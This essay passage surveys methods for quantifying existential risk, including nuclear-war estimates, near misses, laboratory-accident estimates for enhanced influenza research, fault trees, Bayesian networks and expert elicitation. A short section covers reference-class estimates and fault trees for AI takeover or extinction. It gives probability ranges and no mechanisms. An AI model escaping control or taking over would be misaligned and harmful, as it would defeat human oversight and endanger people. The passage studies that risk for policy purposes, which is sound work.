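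Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together also exaggerates the uncertainty, as Beard and colleagues warn, because two extreme values are less likely to occur together than either is alone. Suppose that each range of 0.1 to 0.5 has a 90% chance of containing the right value, and that the errors are independent and lognormal. The 90% range for the final result would then run from about 0.03% to 0.3% per year, so the high end would be ten times the low end instead of 25 times. But independence is doubtful, because someone who was too pessimistic about the first use of a nuclear weapon was probably too pessimistic about what would follow.

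Hellman left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to avoid seeming alarmist. Beard and colleagues call this cherry-picking. How much it lowers the estimate depends on how an analyst would have counted the two crises:

- If both count as events that could have started a crisis, there are five in 50 years. Keeping the one-third chance of escalation raises the final range by two-thirds, to between 0.03% and 0.8% per year.
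- If the chance of escalation also changes, to one in five, the result stays exactly the same.
- If both count as full crises on the scale of 1962, there are three of those in 50 years and the result triples, to between 0.06% and 1.5% per year.

The objection is strongest if the crises over Berlin and the Yom Kippur War were as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, which is a historical judgement that arithmetic can't settle. A 2013 fault tree for accidental nuclear war nevertheless reuses the count.

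### Whether to count near misses

Berlin and the Yom Kippur War are examples of near misses, past events that could have become catastrophes but did not. Gordon Woo, the risk analyst who wrote about the Parkfield earthquakes, argues that analysts should sometimes count such events because a short record often contains no examples of a rare disaster. Woo's example is an event with a true probability of 0.004 per year. The chance that it never happens in 100 years is

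(1 − 0.004)^100 ≈ 0.67

An analyst with only that century's record would therefore have a two in three chance of seeing no events and estimating a rate of zero. If the event happened once, the estimate would be 1% per year, two and a half times too high. These errors would cancel out only when averaged over many centuries.

Beard and colleagues apply the example to asteroids, where near misses are especially useful. Ignoring gravity, an asteroid that crosses a disc around Earth ten times as wide as the planet, at a random point, has a one in 100 chance of hitting Earth. If 40 asteroids of the relevant size crossed the disc in a century, or 0.4 per year, the estimated rate of impacts would be 0.004 per year, even if none of them hit. This estimate is fairly stable because luck affects a count of 40 much less than a count of zero or one.

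Rowe and Beard say that leaving out near misses underestimates the risk, but including them requires deciding what counts. They ask whether an aeroplane that misses a building by two metres is as much of a near miss as one that misses by one. The choice hardly matters for asteroids, because counting those that pass farther from Earth would include more of them but give each a proportionally smaller chance of hitting. It matters for nuclear crises because nobody knows what fraction of crises like the Yom Kippur War would end in nuclear war, so an analyst who counts more of them still has to guess how much each should add to the estimated risk.

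### Two estimates of a laboratory accident

The most extreme disagreement in the survey is about experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible. A laboratory worker could become infected and pass the virus on. Both sides estimated this risk by multiplying the chance of an infection by the chance that it spreads.

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated the rate of laboratory infections from accident records. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. Records from a US government institute showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby then used models that gave a 5% to 60% chance of an infection spreading widely. Multiplying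 each infection rate by that chance gave a probability of wide spread of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose own team had done such experiments, replied in 2015 that these records did not reflect the safety measures in the laboratories concerned. He assumed that improved safety cut the risk at least tenfold, applied further reductions for specific measures such as vaccination, and estimated less than one infection per 10 million worker-years. With similar reductions, he put the chance of onward transmission at between 2.5 and 30 in a million. Multiplying the two estimates gives a chance of at most about 3 in a trillion per worker-year of an infection that spreads beyond the worker.

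Beard and colleagues say that the two results are more than seven orders of magnitude apart. That matches a comparison of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure per laboratory with Fouchier's highest figure per worker. If both are per worker, the gap is between eight and ten orders of magnitude. The infection term accounts for five of those, and the transmission term for the rest. The gap would be even wider if both results were for the same event, because Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a pandemic, while Fouchier estimated the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on at all, which is more likely.

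Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may not describe one with better safeguards. But no accident record could confirm an infection rate as low as one in 10 million worker-years, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how well the safeguards work together. Multiplying their reductions in risk is valid only if each reduction still holds when the other safeguards have failed. A worker who skips one precaution may be more likely to skip another, and a mistake in training can undermine several at once.

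Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had already argued that a research programme of moderate size would pose substantial risks to human life even on optimistic assumptions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for an annual chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in such research in the United States causes a pandemic, although Rowe and Beard note that those exact figures do not appear in the assessment. That range fits Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates better than Fouchier's. A few laboratories at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would produce a risk within it, while at Fouchier's highest rate it would take more than six million workers to reach even 0.002%.

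Even someone who mostly agrees with Fouchier should hesitate to use his final number. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure per worker is right, that chance alone adds 5 in 10 million per worker-year to the estimated risk, more than 100,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate. The chance that the safeguards are less effective than Fouchier assumed therefore matters far more than the risk that remains if they work as intended.

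### Reference classes for artificial intelligence

In each of these models the analyst had some record to start from, even if it was a poor one. It is unclear what record an analyst could use for extinction caused by artificial intelligence. A reference class is the set of past events from which an analyst takes a rate. A car insurer, for example, might use accidents among drivers in the same city. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no suitable class exists for extinction caused by AI. They accept that there is never a single correct class and that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think such an extinction is much further from past experience than a war or a country's exit from the euro.

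Narayanan and Kapoor contrast extinction risk from AI with asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extend the relationship between energy and frequency to larger ones. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise but object to using such estimates in public policy, where a government has to justify costly restrictions to people who may reasonably reject the assumptions.

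In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to build a prior for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) using several reference classes. These include the arrival of a newly intelligent species, other proposed causes of human extinction, past inventions, existing AI systems and defective products. The estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how the classes are interpreted and combined. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and recommends the results only as a starting point.

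The class of past inventions shows how much depends on the way an analyst counts. Freitas-Groff starts with a standard prior that, after n threatening inventions and no extinctions, puts the chance that the next one causes extinction at

0.5 / (n + 1)

With 81 inventions, the estimate is about 0.6%. If the analyst groups the same inventions into seven categories and counts each category once, it is about 6%. These are close to the lowest and highest figures that Freitas-Groff gives for this class. The two estimates differ only because the unit differs, much as Lipsitch and Inglesby got different rates per laboratory and per worker. The class of other extinction risks has a different weakness, since one of its entries is itself a power-law extrapolation from bioterrorism.

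Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep replying with a class that suits its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. That is a fair defence of the method as a way to locate a disagreement, but it doesn't address the objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that any of the classes is similar enough to support a number. The most worrying class is the effect of humans on other animals. Many large species died out soon after people arrived, so a high estimate is easier to defend if superhuman AI would relate to humans roughly as humans did to those species.

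## Fault trees, Bayesian networks and large simulation models

Hellman's estimate follows a single route from a crisis to a nuclear war. Most failures can happen in several ways, some of which require two or more things to go wrong at once. Safety engineers developed fault trees to analyse such failures. The analyst puts the failure at the top of a diagram, writes its possible causes underneath, then the causes of those causes, and continues down to events whose probability someone can estimate.

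Gates join the branches. Under an AND gate, all the events below must happen for the event above to happen. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For two independent events with probabilities p and q, the formulas are

AND: P = p × q

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

In an invented example, a warning system has a 10% chance of giving a false signal in any year, and the officers on duty have a 5% chance of failing to recognise it as false. A mistaken launch by this route needs both failures, so its probability is 0.5%. If an unrelated route adds a 1% chance, combining the two through an OR gate gives a total of just under 1.5%. Halving the officers' error rate would cut the total to about 1.25%, while halving the risk from the other route would cut it to about 1%. Beard and colleagues consider it a particular strength of fault trees that an analyst can use them to compare ways of reducing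 a risk as well as to estimate its size.

Rowe and Beard warn that an analyst may overlook a cause, or may think a combination of events is necessary when part of it would be enough. Both mistakes make the estimate too low. A missing cause removes a branch from an OR gate, and an unnecessary condition multiplies the probability by another number below one. The analyst also has to decide where to stop, because every cause has causes of its own. Rowe and Beard suggest stopping once no important causes remain that a policy could change.

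### A fault tree for accidental nuclear war

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) studied the danger that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In a later RAND Corporation report, *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett lists training exercises, weather and malfunctions among the events that one side might misread. In the 2013 model, such an event leads to war only if a series of checks fails to identify it as a false alarm and leaders then decide to launch. The model treats false alarms as occurring independently and at random. It also allows for crises, when leaders may need less evidence to believe that an attack is under way.

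Barrett and colleagues took the crisis rate from Hellman and gave it a triangular distribution from 0 to 6% per year, with a peak at 2%. The peak is the rate if the Cuban missile crisis was the only crisis in 50 years, and the maximum is the rate if all three of Hellman's possible triggers are counted. The minimum is 0 because such crises may no longer be possible.

Rowe and Beard report the result as a 90% interval from 0.001% to 7% per year. At a constant rate, the chance of an accidental war over a century would be 0.1% at the bottom of that range and 99.9% at the top. The assumed crisis rate never exceeds 6%, so the highest estimates must include some wars that start from false alarms in calmer times.

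The historical record casts some doubt on the top of the range. In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues assume that the relevant warning systems and launch procedures had been in use for about 37 years. At 7% per year, the chance of avoiding an accidental war for that long is about 7%. At 1% per year it is 69%, so the record is little help in distinguishing 1% from 0.001%.

Rowe and Beard argue that such a wide range, with its high upper end, is a reason to pay the risk more attention than risks known to be much lower, such as conventional terrorism. They expect some people to conclude instead that nobody knows enough about the risk to act on it. A simple average supports Rowe and Beard's argument. Someone who gives the 7% rate a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise believes the 0.001% rate, should put the annual risk at about 0.7%, which is 700 times the lower rate.

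But the argument depends on why the upper end of the range is high. A careless analyst can get a wide range by choosing wide inputs, and a hazard should not become a higher priority because someone studied it badly. Rowe and Beard's argument is stronger when the upper end stays high after a lot of research. They mention the possibility that the climate is extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, which scientists have been unable to rule out after a century of work.

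Barrett and colleagues also used their model to test two ways of reducing the risk. According to a summary from IEET, a technology think tank, these were keeping each country's nuclear submarines farther from the other's borders, to give leaders more time to check an alarm, and lowering the alert level part of the time. Both reduced the risk of accidental war, but the summary says their effect on deliberate war should be studied before they are recommended.

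In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett later extended the approach to 14 linked scenarios, including deliberate first strikes, escalation from conventional wars and nuclear terrorism, but did not calculate a total probability. This matches the policy the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) describes in *Risk & Decision Analysis*. The institute quantifies a risk only when it has "a sufficiently rigorous basis for doing so", and rejects both quantifying everything and refusing to quantify anything very uncertain.

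### When safeguards fail together

The simple AND formula can be badly wrong if the events are not independent. Two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will fail together 1% of the time. But suppose that a shared stress, such as a crisis, is present 10% of the time and raises each safeguard's failure rate from 5% to 55%. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, because 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. The chance that both fail is now

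0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325

or 3.25%, more than three times as high.

A Bayesian network represents the stress as a variable with an arrow to each safeguard. Each safeguard has a table of its failure rates in calm periods and under stress. An analyst can also use the network to work backwards from evidence such as near misses. If one safeguard fails, Bayes' theorem gives a 55% probability that the stress is present, up from 10%, and the chance that the other safeguard also fails rises from 10% to 32.5%.

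Beard and colleagues note that an analyst can convert any fault tree into a Bayesian network, citing work in reliability engineering. They also cite a comparison in which Bayesian networks handled dependencies, common causes of failure and uncertainty much better than fault trees did. At the time of their survey, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly. Their nearest example is a 2010 study of catastrophic flooding in China by Li and colleagues, who took some priors from experts and others from separate models.

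A Bayesian network can require an analyst to supply a large number of probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Because there is so little data on existential hazards, many of these will come from the analyst's priors.

Even in the small example, records of each safeguard alone would not show how often both fail together. If the stress raised each failure rate from 1% to 91%, each safeguard would still fail 10% of the time overall, but both would fail together about 8.3% of the time. An analyst who had never seen them under stress could not tell this case from the one that gives 3.25%. The network makes the assumption about stress visible, but someone still has to choose the failure rate under stress.

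### Adapting climate and pandemic models

Researchers can adapt an existing scientific model instead of building a new one. In 2013, Nita Madhav of the catastrophe modelling firm AIR Worldwide adapted a model of pandemic influenza to study the likelihood and impact of a modern version of the 1918 Spanish flu.

For climate change, Rowe and Beard include a 2017 article by Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan, who adapted modelling by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to better reflect uncertainty about future emissions. Xu and Ramanathan gave a 50% chance that warming within eight decades would exceed 3°C, which they called catastrophic. They gave a 5% chance that it would exceed 5°C, which they called "unknown", a category they said included existential threats.

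The 5% is P1 in Baum's formula, the chance of the event itself, and it depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In 2018 the philosopher John Halstead gave a 3.5% chance of warming bad enough for an existential catastrophe, but he assumed that this would take 10°C, twice the warming that the 5% refers to.

Beard and colleagues point out that most such models, including the IPCC's, were not designed to assess catastrophic risks. Catastrophic outcomes therefore appear as outliers, and researchers disagree about whether to treat them as warnings or as model failures. The asteroid models have an advantage because the same laws of motion apply whether or not an asteroid is going to hit Earth, whereas extreme warming may set off processes that a climate model leaves out. Ian Dunlop and David Spratt argued in 2017 that the IPCC's modelling omitted slow feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. After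 correcting for these, they gave a 50% chance of warming above 4°C. Such corrections may be right, but Beard and colleagues are wary of them unless the people making them understand the original model very well.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a good model can produce a number that nobody should take at face value, particularly if the number is tiny. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, so that

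P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

Scientific arguments probably go wrong more often than one time in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. They advise readers to consider separately whether the theory is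 adequate, whether the model applies it properly and whether the calculations are correct. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flawed argument might have made the risk look too high instead of too low. But when the calculated figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. They don't consider tiny estimates hopeless, because a second, independent argument can help. If each argument had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only one time in a million. With the same one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, flaws would add just one in a billion to the risk.

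P(X | not A) is hard to estimate. Setting it to one in ten instead of one in 1,000 would give a final risk of about one in 10,000, and there is seldom a good way to choose between those values. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for replacing it. It also matters much less for larger risks. Adding one in a million to the top of Barrett and colleagues' range would make almost no difference, and adding it to the bottom would raise the estimate by only a tenth.

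### Fault trees for artificial intelligence

In 2016, before the development of large language models, Barrett and Baum published online a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence. According to Rowe and Beard, the tree traces the catastrophe back to six conditions that must all hold, and an analyst would have to find the probabilities of those conditions by other means. In 2017 Barrett, Baum and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used similar modelling to examine why experts disagree about superintelligence.

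When a catastrophe requires a chain of six conditions, its estimated probability is very sensitive to small differences of opinion about each one. If each has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the catastrophe has a probability of 1.6%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 90% it is 53%. Someone who estimates each condition without assuming that the earlier ones hold may forget that the sixth is probably more likely if the first five hold, and so get a total that is much too low.

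Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the organisation SaferAI, argued that AI risk modelling needs two closely connected parts: mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm (scenario building), and then estimating how likely and how severe each pathway is (risk estimation). They explain how to adapt fault trees, Bayesian networks and other methods from safety engineering to advanced AI. The other methods include event trees, which work forwards from an initial event to its possible consequences.

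They surveyed existing work and found it fragmented. Some researchers measure what AI systems can do, some write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and others put numbers on parts of a risk. A capability test might show that a system could help someone carry out an attack. But the risk also depends on how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, and a scenario shows where each of those numbers fits.

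Splitting a scenario into steps partly answers the objection from Narayanan and Kapoor that no past events are similar enough to extinction caused by AI. There may be records of how often some steps happen, such as the failure of a security measure, even if there are none for the final outcome. The modeller still has to rely on judgement for the other steps.

### How the ten methods compare

Beard and colleagues graded the ten methods as follows, with an asterisk on their less certain grades.

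| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
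| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar procedures | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Every method has at least one grade of Low or Very Low. Bayesian networks, adapted models and procedures such as Delphi have the best grades overall, but all three are hard to use. Beard and colleagues were unsure how useful fault trees and Bayesian networks are, because a model that leaves out something important can give decision-makers false confidence.

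Tonn and Stiefel proposed giving the results of every method to a panel of experts, who would then make an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues think this would blur the differences between the methods and discourage researchers by adding work. They prefer that researchers choose the methods that suit their resources and purpose.

Rowe and co-authors' main practical recommendation is to use structured expert elicitation more often. They suggest it for any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report and for artificial intelligence, where researchers have mostly relied on unstructured surveys. It would also help with fault trees and Bayesian networks, which need expert judgements wherever there is no data.

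David Manheim's unpublished 2018 interviews with infectious disease experts show how much the procedure can matter. The experts tended to reject the idea that a natural disease could kill a billion people. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason it was impossible, then had them consider what properties such a disease would need. They then reached a reasonable degree of consensus. One expert still thought it impossible, but now gave a reason, arguing that public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

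Careful questioning can't supply knowledge that the experts lack. Rowe and Beard cite a 2014 study in which a Delphi panel could not agree on how quickly patients with hepatitis C move between stages of the disease, a subject with far more evidence than human extinction. They think such disagreement is useful in a field where people are often overconfident. That seems right, as long as whoever reports the result includes the disagreement rather than just an average.

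### When a better estimate is worth the effort

Baum argues in a 2020 reply to the survey that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results, so better analysis generally requires more investment. The survey's grades mostly fit this pattern, but Beard and colleagues consider weighting forecasters by their record harder than an ordinary survey and no better on any criterion.

In a letter introducing the reply, Baum wrote that "many decisions could depend on how the risks are quantified". But the reply argues that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability, and that analysts should aim to support real decisions. Suppose that moving submarines farther away would be worthwhile if the annual risk of accidental nuclear war exceeded 0.0005%. Barrett and colleagues' whole range is above that, so a government would not need a more precise estimate. If the move were worthwhile only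 above 1%, the decision would depend on where in the range the true risk lay, and further research could be valuable.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, replied to Baum that July. They accepted a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argued that people who study existential risk could easily do better on both. For example, their original survey cites evidence that most people can learn to judge their own uncertainty reliably with a few hours of training and free tools, and that a single hour of training in probability noticeably improves forecasts. Researchers can also explain their reasoning and state how confident they are with almost no extra effort. The survey suggests that many don't because they worry that admitting uncertainty may make them seem less credible.

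The July reply also says that the context in which people quantify a risk affects which claims are appropriate. Hellman's deliberately cautious figure for nuclear war may have made sense for persuading governments to commission a proper study. But it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to move the submarines, because too low an estimate could make a worthwhile measure look like a waste of money.
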